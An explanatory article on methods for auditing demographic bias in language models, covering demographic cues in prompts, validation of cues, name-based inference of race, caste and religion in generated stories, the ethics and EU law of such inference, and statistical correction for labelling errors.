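In their 2024 study of ChatGPT, Eloundou and colleagues used names to signal a user's group because ChatGPT often has the user's name. Its Memory feature carries facts from one chat to the next, and the most common stored fact was the user's name. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats. The study found no significant gender gap in answer quality and very few harmful stereotypes.

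The study used 1.1 million real English prompts from ChatGPT Plus users. To protect their privacy, the researchers removed personal details and had a language model read the prompts instead of people. Human raters checked the model's judgements on two public collections of chats. OpenAI also reviewed everything it published from the private data, including task names, to make sure it was too generic to identify anyone. Because the prompts are private, outsiders can't rerun the study on the same data, but they can use the same method.

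The grading model saw two replies to the same prompt without knowing which had gone to a man and which to a woman. It had to decide which assignment of the replies, if either, would be a harmful stereotype. The score is the rate of stereotyped pairs minus the rate of reversed ones. For example, in a request for projects for "ECE", the abbreviation can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time whatever the name, a quarter of pairs will give education to the woman and engineering to the man by chance, and another quarter will do the opposite, so the score is zero.

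The researchers had to hide the groups from the grader. In early versions that revealed them, the grader labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when the researchers swapped the groups.

The study compared models before and after reinforcement learning, the late stage of training that rewards preferred replies. Across the models and tasks compared, the later versions had roughly a third to a twelfth as much bias as the earlier ones. Harmful racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender ones, with exceptions such as recommending Asian restaurants to users with Asian names. The results on race are less reliable because the grader agreed less closely with human raters on race than on gender.

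Later research has paid more attention to the choice of cue. Weeber and colleagues compared six cues and found that a name in the system prompt was the weakest. ChatGPT's use of stored names is similar, so OpenAI's low rates may partly reflect how weak a cue names are. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that names miss differences in writing style and topic, and they published the format ChatGPT used for user profiles so that others could test traits such as religion or disability.

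### Do different cues agree?

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of agreement between cues. It used 14.8 million prompts and three models: Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The users in the prompts were Black or white and male or female. They asked questions whose right answer never depended on race or gender: whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, or whether something that had happened to them was illegal.

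The researchers built 14,440 base requests and signalled the user's group in each of them in four ways. For names, they drew on three lists and kept the 50 most typical of each combination of race and gender. For dialect, they had a model translate the requests into African American English and a native speaker review the result. For earlier conversations, they used two collections of real chats with American users. For explicit labels, they used stored notes such as "User is a Black male".

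For each request, they subtracted the answer without a cue from the answer with one, then correlated the shifts from different cues across requests. If two cues for Black users had the same effect, the correlation would be close to 1.

| Shifts compared, for users of the same race | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One list of names and another | 0.99 |
| One collection of conversations and the other | 0.92 |
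| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

The correlation between Black names and white names was also about 0.99, as high as the correlation between lists of names, so most of the agreement between lists must come from the effect of adding a name at all. Across all cues, the way a prompt signalled race mattered more than which race it signalled. Shifts for Black and white users correlated at 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, while shifts for one race correlated at only 0.66 when the kind of cue differed.

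Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question, so the high correlations they report between cues (0.91 to 0.96) do not necessarily contradict this. For example, a model will tell someone with chest pain to see a doctor under almost any cue. Tonneau and colleagues removed the part of the answer shared across cues by subtracting the no-cue answer.

The choice of cue also changed which group appeared to be favoured. Three models and three kinds of advice gave nine cases. In eight of them, one cue put Black users ahead and another put them behind, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two estimates did not overlap. The count for gender was also eight. A single cue pointed in the opposite direction from the majority of cues in the same case 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

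The majority direction is not ground truth. Dialect results differed from it in six of the nine cases for race, and dialect may be the cue that matters most for people who write in it. Many of the gaps were small, and results for names and earlier conversations were usually close to parity. But an audit that reports only whether a model favours one group would often have reached a different conclusion with a different cue.

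Every answer in this experiment was yes, no or a number, so the result does not directly cover free text. Reference letters, for example, can differ in warmth, detail or emphasis, which a salary figure does not capture.

### Dialect in open-ended prompts

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) gives more direct evidence on free text. Two small open models responded in one sentence to each of 2,219 sentence openings from BOLD, the benchmark based on Wikipedia. In some prompts, the user claimed to be Black, Singaporean or white. In others, the instruction was in African American English or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, while the sentence opening stayed in standard English.

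A classifier scored how negatively each reply portrayed its subject, and the researchers subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia text. On a scale from 0 to 1, replies to users who said they were Black were 0.005 less negative than replies to white users, while replies to instructions in African American English were 0.006 more negative. Replies were 0.008 less negative when users said they were Singaporean, but 0.016 more negative when the instructions were in Singlish. Gemma, one of the two models, also completed fewer sentences for users who said they were Black. Nearly all of these failures were replies such as a request for the full prompt, and few were outright refusals.

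So the direction of the gap depended on the cue in free text as well. But the differences are tiny, and each dialect was represented by one fixed instruction. The one for African American English began with "Yo", and the models may have been reacting to that particular wording. Weeber and colleagues included one open-ended task, 166 requests for writing on political issues, and found significant differences between groups in only three of 18 combinations of cue and trait. Tonneau and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that cue effects extend beyond fixed answers. That seems right, but neither study shows how far cues would disagree in a full-length letter or story.

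### Which cues survive validation

An evaluator who uses a cultural practice as a cue has to show that people connect it with the intended group. Vedula and colleagues did this for their benchmark, which adapts questions from BBQ and, for caste, from its Indian version, BharatBBQ. Their version replaces BBQ's old man and young man with "Person A has wrinkles" and "Person B has smooth skin".

They drew 140 candidate cues from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense associations, and turned each into a sentence. Annotators wrote down the group that the sentence brought to mind, or answered "Neutral" or "Don't know". The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

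κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is how often pairs of annotators agreed and *P*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Sixty cues reached the threshold of 0.60.

No cue for race reached the required level of agreement. Annotators did not agree, for example, that blue eyes signal a white person, so the researchers dropped race from the benchmark. Non-binary gender and British nationality had no validated cues either. The absence of these groups is not evidence that models treat them fairly. Validating cues makes a test more trustworthy for the groups that remain, but it also limits which groups the test can measure.

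The caste cues show the same problem on a smaller scale. Only six of the 16 candidate cues were kept. Three of these indicate a Brahmin, such as wearing a *janeu*, the sacred thread. Only one indicates a Dalit, "is outcast", and it is close to an explicit label. None indicate Scheduled Tribes or Other Backward Classes, two of India's four legal categories.

The same ten annotators in India, recruited online and selected only by country, judged every caste cue. Ten judgements per cue is not far below the average of about 16 for the other 124 sentences, which 100 people judged in batches of twenty. Relying on the same ten people is the greater weakness, because practices vary by region and jati, and a Dalit annotator might recognise signs that a Brahmin one would miss.

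As in BBQ, the correct answer to the benchmark's main questions is "unknown". If *A* is the share of "unknown" answers and *s* is the share of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype, the bias score is (1 − *A*)(2*s* − 1). A model that answers "unknown" 27% of the time, and whose other answers fit the stereotype 71% of the time, scores 0.31.

The eight open models had a higher average score when practices or attributes signalled the groups than when the prompt named them, which gave an average of 0.05. Accuracy stayed at 0.93 or above when the added sentences contained irrelevant details, such as a blue pen, so the extra text alone did not cause the difference. Caste had the highest mean score at 0.60 (0.49 to 0.71 across models), followed by socioeconomic status at 0.43, age at 0.30, region at 0.15 and religion at 0.11. Gender had the lowest. The three commercial models scored much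 lower overall, at 0.03 to 0.10, but Claude 4.5 Haiku still scored 0.23 on caste. Putting five worked examples in the prompt reduced the open models' average to 0.06 overall and 0.23 for caste.

Some of the gap between caste and religion may come from the wording of the cues. "Is outcast" states a disadvantage, as "is homeless" does for poverty, whereas "prays namaz" does not. A model could associate outcasts with trouble without associating Dalits with it. The wording can't explain the whole result, though, because three of the open models also scored between 0.39 and 0.48 on caste when the prompt named the castes. The test also asks for one-word answers, so it does not show how these models would write about a Dalit applicant in a letter.

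### Reactions to words or to groups

A critic could say that all these experiments measure how models react to words, and that it is wrong to call the result racial or caste bias. Tonneau and colleagues provide good evidence for this view. When they asked their models to guess each user's race, Llama-3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified over 99% of Black users from explicit labels, but at most 15% from dialect and under 2% from earlier conversations. OLMo2 never classified a user as Black based on dialect, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in its answers than in those of the other two models.

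Neplenbroek and colleagues found something similar with conversations. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the two groups furthest apart differed by about $360 on average, but recommendations from two individual conversations could differ by $20,000. The topic was usually the best predictor, with chats about luxury travel leading to higher figures and chats about job hunting to lower ones.

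The reply is that users receive the answers their words produce, whatever the mechanism. Younger users talked about job hunting more often, and their recommended salaries were slightly lower. If a group affects the answers only through the cues its members use, the gap between groups *G*′ and *G*″ is

Σ [*p*(*c* | *G*′) − *p*(*c* | *G*″)] × *B*(*c*)

summed over all cues *c*, where *p*(*c* | *G*′) is the share of requests from *G*′ that contain the cue and *B*(*c*) is the average result for such requests. Suppose 40% of one group's requests and 2% of another's are in a dialect that lowers the chance of good advice by five points. The first group is then worse off by 0.38 × 5, or 1.9 points, even if the model never identifies anyone's group.

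This reply is convincing for cues that people really use, but it also limits what an evaluator can claim. A cue experiment can show that a model gives worse advice to requests in African American English. To conclude that the model gives worse advice to Black users, an evaluator also needs to know how many Black users write that way to a chatbot, and few evaluators have such figures. Explicit labels can also occur in real use, even though people seldom write them, because, as Haq and Saldías point out, a chatbot with a memory can store an identity the user mentioned once and attach it to every later request.

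### Choosing and reporting several cues

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a writing assistant in India writes equally good cover letters for Dalit and Brahmin applicants. The evaluator should first ask people from both groups how caste comes up in real requests. They might mention surnames, a village, a scholarship for Scheduled Castes or membership of a Dalit students' association. The evaluator should then choose at least two of these cues and add an explicit label, which gives a result for every group even when no natural cue works.

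The evaluator should then test each cue on annotators from the region, drawn from several castes. They should be able to name the group unprompted, and the evaluator should set the threshold for agreement beforehand. If no natural cue for a group passes, the evaluator should keep the group in the evaluation, use only its label, and say so in the report.

In the next step, which Tonneau and colleagues call a cue audit, the evaluator asks the model to guess the applicant's caste from each cue, compares the length and reading level of the prompts, and lists what else the cue suggests. A scholarship for Scheduled Castes also suggests a low family income, so the Brahmin applicant's prompt needs to mention a scholarship for low-income students. Every cue should have a matched cue like this, several wordings, and two controls, one with an irrelevant detail and one with nothing added.

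The report should give the gap and margin of error for each cue separately, along with the range across cues. Suppose letters for the Brahmin applicant mention leadership 6 points more often with surnames, 1 point more often with labels, and 2 points less often with scholarships. The average gap is under 2 points, which doesn't describe any of the three cues. If the surname gap is clearly larger than chance, the evaluator can report that the assistant writes weaker letters for applicants with Dalit surnames, and that the other cues did not show the same gap. Each extra cue means more letters to generate and check. An evaluator who can test only two cues should use the label and whichever natural cue appears most often in real requests.

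## Reading group membership from the output

Cue experiments cover the people in a prompt. When a model invents people, the evaluator has to identify their groups from the generated text, and each decision about how to do this can change the group counts.

### From one story to a set of labels

Suppose a model writes: "Dr Okafor adjusted her mask. Her resident, Priya, read out the scan of a retired teacher, and they agreed to operate." The evaluator first lists the people: a surgeon, a resident and a patient. The evaluator then works out which names and pronouns refer to the same person, which is called coreference resolution. "Her" refers to Dr Okafor both times. "They" refers to the two doctors together, so it doesn't suggest that either is non-binary.

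The evaluator then collects the cues for each person and assigns groups. The labels depend on whether names count as evidence of ethnicity:

| Character | Gender | Ethnicity from explicit statements | Ethnicity with names allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Okafor | woman | unknown | probably Black |
| Priya | unknown | unknown | probably Asian |
| The patient | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Priya's gender is unknown because this evaluator infers gender only from pronouns, titles and words such as "sister". Six of the nine labels are "unknown", which is normal for a short text. A method without an unknown class would have to guess all six, and such guesses tend to favour the largest group.

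An evaluation report should also give the size of the unknown class. Zheng and colleagues point out that their score would be the same for two models whose labelled characters had the same mix of groups, even if one model's characters were seldom labelled. Against human labels, their explicit-evidence extractor had a precision of 0.905 (the share of its labels that were right) and a recall of 0.945 (the share of the correct labels it found).

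A rule to extract only stated attributes can still leave room for guesswork. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), a language model extracted only the gender and the nationality or ethnicity stated in each story, but the researchers then treated nationality as ethnicity. That is risky for a character from Brazil, who could be of any race. Race was mostly stated as well for characters from racially diverse countries, which reduced the problem.

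Language models now do much of this extraction, and names in the text can bias their labels. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers put 200 names into 211 biographical passages and changed nothing else. The models' labels reflected racial stereotypes associated with the names. An evaluator who wants a model to rate how competent a character seems should therefore replace the names with placeholders first and assign the groups in a separate pass.

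### A pipeline for 500,000 stories

Shieh and colleagues' study of omission and subordination is still one of the most complete examples of such a pipeline. It tested five models from 2023, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.0, so its results do not describe current models. Each model wrote 1,000 stories for each of 100 prompts about school, work, and relationships with friends, siblings or partners.

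The researchers used GPT-3.5 to find the characters and their cues in every story. They asked it for each character's name, or "Unspecified" if there was none, and for every word that referred to that character. A program then removed hallucinations by deleting any name or word that did not occur in the story.

The researchers tested the extractor on 4,600 stories they had labelled by hand. The ready-made version found only 80.4% of gender references (its recall), and 92.3% of those it reported were correct (its precision). It had particular trouble with "they", often confusing one non-binary character with a group of people. After the researchers trained it on 150 more hand-labelled stories, chosen for such difficult cases, recall rose to 97.0% and precision to 98.0%. Without this training, many of the missed references would have been to non-binary characters, who were already the rarest.

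The references were then matched against gendered word lists to assign each character a gender. A character with no match was labeled "Unspecified", and one with matches in more than one list was labeled "Unsure".

The researchers had to infer race from first names because 90.9% of the responses referred to people by first name only, and the US census publishes data only on surnames. They used records of 27.4 million Florida voters who had stated their own race. These covered five of their seven categories: white, Black, Latino, American Indian or Alaska Native, and a combined Asian and Pacific Islander group. For the other two, Middle Eastern or North African and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, they used the countries of origin of 706,165 people on Wikipedia. They rejected a dataset of mortgage applicants because 82% of the people in it were white.

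The pipeline assigned racial shares to 99.98% of the 612,181 named characters, but the prompts asked for about 850,000 characters, so more than a quarter had no name to match. In one ChatGPT 4 story, an American doctor treats an unnamed Inuit elder, whom only a text search for "Inuit" could find. The word occurred in 13 of the 500,000 stories, and in 12 of them the Inuit character was a sick patient.

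### Splitting a name between groups

Many names are common in several groups. Fractional counting, which Shieh and colleagues took from work on the race of academic authors, splits each name in proportion to the people who have it. For a group *a*:

ℓₐ(name) = (people with the name who belong to *a*) / (all people with the name)

The group's share of *n* characters is then the average of these fractions:

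*p*(*a*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓₐ(nameᵢ)

Suppose 55% of people called Jordan are white, 30% Black, 10% Latino and 5% Asian (these shares are invented), and a model's outputs mention 40 people with that name. One option is to assign every Jordan to the most likely group, which would count all 40 as white.

| Method | White | Black | Latino | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional counting | 22 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
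| Likeliest group | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Assigning each name to its most likely group counts everyone named Jordan as white, including those who are not. Across all names, this undercounts Black Americans, because many of them have names that are more common among white people.

Fractional counting avoids this, but it assumes that the model's characters with a given name divide among groups in the same proportions as real people with that name. Even if the rest of the story makes all 40 Jordans read as Black, the method still counts 22 of them as white. It can also make a cast look more diverse than any reader would find it. In the Florida data, 88.0% of people called John are white, so a model that named every character John would score as 12% non-white.

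The models used almost no names with more than a 24% likelihood of belonging to a Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and searches for "Native Hawaiian", "Pacific Islander" and "Samoa" found no stories. Yet in the stories about work, the group's measured share was 0.66 of its census share, the best figure for any minority. Nearly all of that measured share must have come from small fractions of names that readers would associate with other groups. Evaluators who use fractional counting should therefore also report how many characters have names clearly associated with each group.

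### Omission and subordination

For omission, Shieh and colleagues used the prompts without a power difference between characters and calculated a representation ratio:

*R* = (group's share of characters) / (group's share of a reference distribution)

Each ratio divides a group's share of the characters by its share of a reference population, usually taken from US census data, so a ratio of 1 means that the two shares match. White characters made up 71.0% to 84.1% of the total, depending on the model and subject, and their median ratio was 1.25 for school stories and 1.34 for work stories. For racial minorities, the median ratios ranged from 0.22 to 0.66. Characters with non-binary pronouns had a ratio of 0.10.

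The lowest racial ratio, 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters in stories about work, is partly due to the choice of reference. The census had no such category, so the researchers used the group's 3.8% share of people on Wikipedia, which includes people from around the world. People of this descent were about 1% of the US population in 2020. Measured against that, the ratio would be roughly 0.8.

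For subordination, the researchers turned to the prompts with unequal roles:

*S* = (group's share of subordinate characters) / (group's share of dominant characters)

Here, a ratio above 1 means the group appears more often in the weaker role. Maria, a name that is 72.3% Latino in the Florida data, was the struggling student in 13,580 of 75,000 school stories and the star student who helps in 364. John was the star 5,239 times and the struggling student 3,005 times. Ahmed was the struggling student 134 times and never the star.

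Most names in the stories were typically white, so they would dominate a simple ratio. The researchers recalculated the ratio using only names with more than a 1% likelihood of belonging to the group, then more than 2%, and so on up to 100%, and took the median. They did this separately for women and men. Minority groups were subordinated in 104 of 120 combinations of model, subject, race and gender, while white characters were subordinated in one of 30.

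The most extreme ratios in the study are also the least stable. Claude 2.0 had a ratio of 1,308.6 for Latino boys in school stories. It wrote 15,000 such stories with two roles, so boys with Latino names can have been the star in about a dozen of them at most. A few more would have cut the ratio sharply without changing its direction. A single name that a model reuses often can also skew a ratio. Characters named Amari, a name that is 86.4% Black, were the star student 1,251 times and struggled twice, almost entirely because PaLM 2 kept reusing the name. The number of combinations that point the same way is better evidence than the size of any one ratio.

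Researchers still use representation ratios. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) applied a name classifier to surnames that three language models had invented for academic paper authors, and compared them with the surnames of real authors. English and other Western names appeared 1.5 to 1.6 times as often as expected, and Korean names 1.4 to 1.8 times. The researchers considered the overall bias modest. None of the classifier's twelve categories was African, so it could not classify a surname like Okafor correctly.

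### Adding an address

When the people are real, researchers often know where they live as well as what they are called. The standard US method for combining the two is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with the racial shares for a surname in the census and adjusts them for the place:

*P*(*a* | surname, place) = *P*(*a* | surname) × *P*(place | *a*) / Σ_b *P*(*b* | surname) × *P*(place | *b*)

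The sum in the denominator runs over all groups *b* and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and that a person with that surname lives in a suburb with 1% of the state's Black residents and 4% of its white residents. The products are 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016, so the probability that the person is Black falls from 60% to 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.016), or about 27%.

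The example also shows the main weakness of BISG. It is likely to classify a Black person in a mostly white suburb as white, and such suburbs tend to be richer. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) found that BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas of North Carolina and more than 65% in the richest. An audit that relied on BISG could therefore miss discrimination against well-off Black people.

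BISG is of little use for stories, where most characters have neither a surname nor an address.

### Asking a language model about a name

A language model is trained on many texts that mention people's names together with their ethnicity or religion, so it can classify a name without a special dataset. In *Enriching Datasets with Demographics through Large Language Models*, AlNuaimi, Marti and colleagues (2024) found that most of the twelve models they tried correctly identified the race of Florida voters 75% to 85% of the time.

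Dasanaike compared this approach with BISG on 10,000 Florida voters, 2,500 from each of four groups. Each prompt contained a voter's name and county, and the model had to choose one of the four groups. Google's Gemini 3 Flash performed best among the main models.

| Correctly classified, Florida | BISG | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| White | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| Black | 48.8% | 81.7% |
| Hispanic | 88.8% | 92.3% |
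| Asian | 48.5% | 72.8% |
| All | 68.2% | 83.8% |

Half of the 15.6-point gap came from first names, which BISG did not use. When Gemini was given only the surname and county, its accuracy was 76.0%. The comparison also somewhat disadvantaged BISG, because it used counties when BISG can use single city blocks, and because the equal-sized groups gave full weight to the people BISG classifies worst. On a sample of local officials who were about 65% white, Gemini scored 90.4% and BISG 84.5%.

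The models' training data may also have included some of the answers, since North Carolina publishes its voter file online. Dasanaike considers this less likely for Florida, where people have to request the file, although researchers have shared copies of it. Gemini's accuracy was almost the same in both states, so any benefit from training on the files was probably small or similar in each.

### Where names carry the trait, and where they don't

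No classifier that sees only names can beat a limit set by the names themselves. If *p*(*n*) is the share of people with name *n*, and *p*(*a* | *n*) the share of those people who belong to group *a*, the highest possible accuracy is

Σₙ *p*(*n*) × maxₐ *p*(*a* | *n*)

If four groups of equal size used the same names in the same proportions, the limit on accuracy would be 25% for any model. A better model can get closer to the limit in a particular country, but it can't raise it.

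Dasanaike tested how well Gemini could infer religious sect from names in Lebanon, where the voter roll records each person's sect. Gemini classified 3,500 names in Arabic script, 500 from each of seven sects, and was right 64.3% of the time, but its accuracy varied widely between sects. It correctly identified 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are very distinctive, and 86.4% of Shia voters, who often have names such as Hussein and Ali. It identified only 12.2% of Roman Catholics, slightly worse than picking one of the seven sects at random, probably because their names overlap with those of other Christians.

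The same problem arises with caste in India. Gemini distinguished Scheduled Caste from Scheduled Tribe members of parliament in 129 of 130 cases, but these are public figures, and the model may have used information about them from its training data. Two other samples, one from land records in Bihar and one of village heads in Rajasthan, are a better test. Each has 75 people from each legal category.

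| Correctly classified by Gemini | Bihar | Rajasthan |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Castes | 97.3% | 48.0% |
| Scheduled Tribes | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| Other Backward Classes | 60.0% | 57.3% |
| General | 80.0% | 50.7% |
| All | 74.0% | 57.0% |

Surnames such as Paswan and Dusadh are well known in Bihar as Scheduled Caste names, while names in the Rajasthan sample had no consistent caste markers. The pattern was reversed for Scheduled Tribes, so neither state is easier for both groups. With 75 people per category, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 11 points, but the gap for Scheduled Castes is far larger.

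The prompt required one of the four categories and did not offer "unknown", so the label for any unclear name was a guess. GLM-4.7, an open model from China, correctly identified 85.3% of the General category in Rajasthan but 4.0% of the Scheduled Castes. An evaluator who used it there would find hardly any Dalits and might blame the model that wrote the stories for leaving them out. For stories set in places like Rajasthan, having human readers look for rituals and named castes is better than relying on surnames.

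Estimates of each group's share can be close to correct even when many individual labels are wrong. Gemini estimated from names that 80.2% of a sample of Indian voters were Hindu and 13.9% Muslim, compared with 79.8% and 14.2% in the census. But it estimated the Indigenous share of Costa Rican voters at 0.2%, compared with 2.4% in the census. Errors in opposite directions may cancel out in one population but not in another. An evaluator who knows the error rates can partly correct the estimated shares.

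### The case against inferring identity from names

In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) argue that much of the work that infers demographic traits from names is invalid and that some of it is unethical. They are especially concerned about race and gender, the two traits language researchers most often infer this way.

They raise three problems with validity. First, nobody can know the error rate without asking the people concerned, and even then, a rate measured on US social scientists doesn't apply to users in India. Second, some names carry no information about the trait. If 60% of people called Miaoran are women, labelling every Miaoran a woman mislabels the other 40%. Dropping such names changes who is in the sample. Third, a group label can refer to how people identify, how others see them or how they grew up, and a name may fit one of these but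 not the others.

The first ethical objection is that errors fall unevenly across groups. Gautam and colleagues cite a test by Lockhart and colleagues (2023) on nearly 20,000 authors who had reported their own race and gender. Tools for inferring race mislabelled 55% to 75% of Filipino, Black, and Middle Eastern and North African authors, but fewer than 10% of white, Chinese and Korean ones. Tools that recognise only two genders mislabel every non-binary person. Labelling can misgender people or, even when correct, endanger members of a persecuted minority. People also keep using published labels and tools for years after their makers have acknowledged the problems.

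#### When the character is invented

Several of these objections are weaker for Dr Okafor. The character has no self-identified group, so no label can misgender or expose anyone. The evaluator can also measure the error rate by asking readers which group the text suggests to them. Gautam and colleagues themselves call work on imaginary people "marginally acceptable", but caution that it reinforces the idea that names reveal identity.

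The objection about meaning still applies to Shieh and colleagues. They want to measure harm to readers, which depends on perceived identity, but their fractions come from how Florida voters describe themselves. If 55% of voters with a given name identify as white, nearly all readers may still perceive the name as white, or as Black. Evaluators could fix this by replacing the voter data with a survey of readers from the audience they care about. The survey would also show which names readers don't associate with any race, and those belong in the unknown class.

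Names should also count as only one cue among several, and a pronoun or explicit statement in the story should override what a name suggests. With these precautions, counting invented characters by name is a reasonable way to study race and ethnicity in countries where names indicate them, provided the evaluator reports the results as what the names suggest rather than as the characters' actual identities.

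#### When the person is real

Gautam and colleagues consider it unacceptable to infer real people's identities from their names. They make an exception for research on how others perceive a name, which covers most of the cue experiments in the previous section. In those experiments, the evaluator invents people named Lakisha and Emily and doesn't need to guess any actual user's race.

The best argument for estimating people's race is that discrimination can go unmeasured when nobody has recorded race. The US consumer finance regulator has therefore used BISG to look for unequal treatment by lenders that are not allowed to ask borrowers their race. Fractional estimates for a large population also do less harm than labeling each person. But the errors in the Lockhart test were largest for some of the groups that such an audit is meant to protect, and in North Carolina errors grew with income.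 So estimates about real people are worth having only as totals, and only if people in a sample from the same population have stated their own identities. Without that sample, Gautam and colleagues are right to reject the estimates.

### What the law allows for real users

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* list these categories, which include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Gender, age and caste are not on the list, though a court might well treat caste as ethnic origin. Inferring a listed trait can count as processing this data, as can recording it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that a spouse's name is sensitive data if it indirectly reveals someone's sexual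 orientation.

The EU's AI Act contains an exception for bias testing that previously covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, replaced the old rule with a new Article 4a. Any provider of an AI system or model may now use the exception, and so may any "deployer", an organisation that uses a system in its work. A company that offers a writing assistant therefore qualifies even if the assistant is not high-risk.

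The processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect or correct bias that is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that it be necessary. EU data protection authorities objected in January 2026, the National Law Review reported. Lawmakers restored the strict version, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

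Article 4a also sets six conditions. The company must be unable to test for and correct the bias using other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes. It must control who has access. It may not pass the data to other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Finally, it must record why the processing was necessary. The rest of the GDPR still applies, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. For systems that are not high-risk, the article permits this testing but does not require it.

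If the company wants to know whether its assistant writes worse cover letters for Muslims, it can test this with invented applicants, so the first condition probably rules out guessing real users' religion from their names. Tests with invented applicants can't measure how many Muslim users write in ways that lead to worse letters, so the company has a better case for using real data to answer that question. Even then, it could ask volunteers to state their religion, since explicit consent is a separate exception under the GDPR. A volunteer's answer is also more accurate than a guess.

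If the company does infer religion or ethnicity, the ban on sharing data may prevent it from sending users' names to another firm's model. It would then need a model that runs on its own computers. Dasanaike trained a small open model for this purpose on 1,200 Florida names that Gemini had labelled, and it reached 79.7% accuracy on new names, compared with Gemini's 83.3%. The same small model, trained on 800 Lebanese names, reached only 58.0%, compared with Gemini's 75.5%.

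None of these rules restrict what an evaluator may infer about Dr Okafor, who is fictional, because personal data must relate to an identifiable living person. The rules do apply if a model writes about a real politician, or if the stories come from users' stored chats and contain details about those users.

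## How labelling errors distort the measured gap

Any person, name list or language model that applies a group function to stories will get some labels wrong. These errors change both the count of a group's characters and the measured gap between how those characters and everyone else fare. An evaluator can usually correct both figures, but only with some reliable human labels.

### Correcting a count

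A labeller's sensitivity is its recall, the share of a group's members that it labels as members. Its specificity is the share of non-members that it labels as non-members. Suppose a model's stories contain 1,000 characters, 100 of them Dalit, and the labeller has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It finds 80 of the 100 Dalit characters and wrongly adds 45 of the other 900. The evaluator counts 125, or 12.5%, when the true share is 10%. In general:

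observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected share is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.075 / 0.75, which recovers the true 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, and shows that the uncorrected figure is too high when the true share is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity) and too low when it is above. For the labeller in the example, that threshold is 20%, so it overcounts every group with a smaller share. A group that makes up 2% of characters would appear to make up 6.5%, so a model that had nearly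 left the group out would seem to include it.

### Comparisons when the errors are random

Suppose 50% of the Dalit characters in the stories are poor, compared with 30% of the others, so the true gap is 20 points. Of the 125 characters labelled Dalit, 80 are Dalit, so the labeller's precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is 0.64. Of the 875 labelled as not Dalit, 855 are not Dalit, so the negative predictive value (NPV) is 0.977.

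If the errors have nothing to do with poverty, each labelled group is simply a mixture of the two true ones. Write *r*₁ for the true poverty rate among Dalit characters and *r*₀ for the rate among the others:

rate among those labelled Dalit = PPV × *r*₁ + (1 − PPV) × *r*₀

rate among the rest = (1 − NPV) × *r*₁ + NPV × *r*₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × true gap

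The factor here is PPV + NPV − 1 = 0.64 + 0.977 − 1, or about 0.62, so the true gap of 20 points is measured as about 12. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues prove an equivalent result in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) and use it to adjust tolerances. An evaluator who will accept a true gap of up to 5 points should flag any measured gap above about 3. If PPV and NPV add up to 1, the labels carry no information and the measured gap is zero, whatever the true gap.

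The factor also depends on how common the group is. If the same labeller were applied to a group that made up 2% of characters, its PPV would fall to 0.25 and the factor to 0.24, so a 20-point gap would be measured as about 5 points. The rarer the group, the more the labeller inflates its count and the more it shrinks the measured gap.

### Errors that depend on the outcome

Labelling errors can push the measured gap in any direction when they depend on the thing being compared. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, call it a widespread misconception that labelling errors always shrink gaps. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the real gap is at least as large as the measured one.

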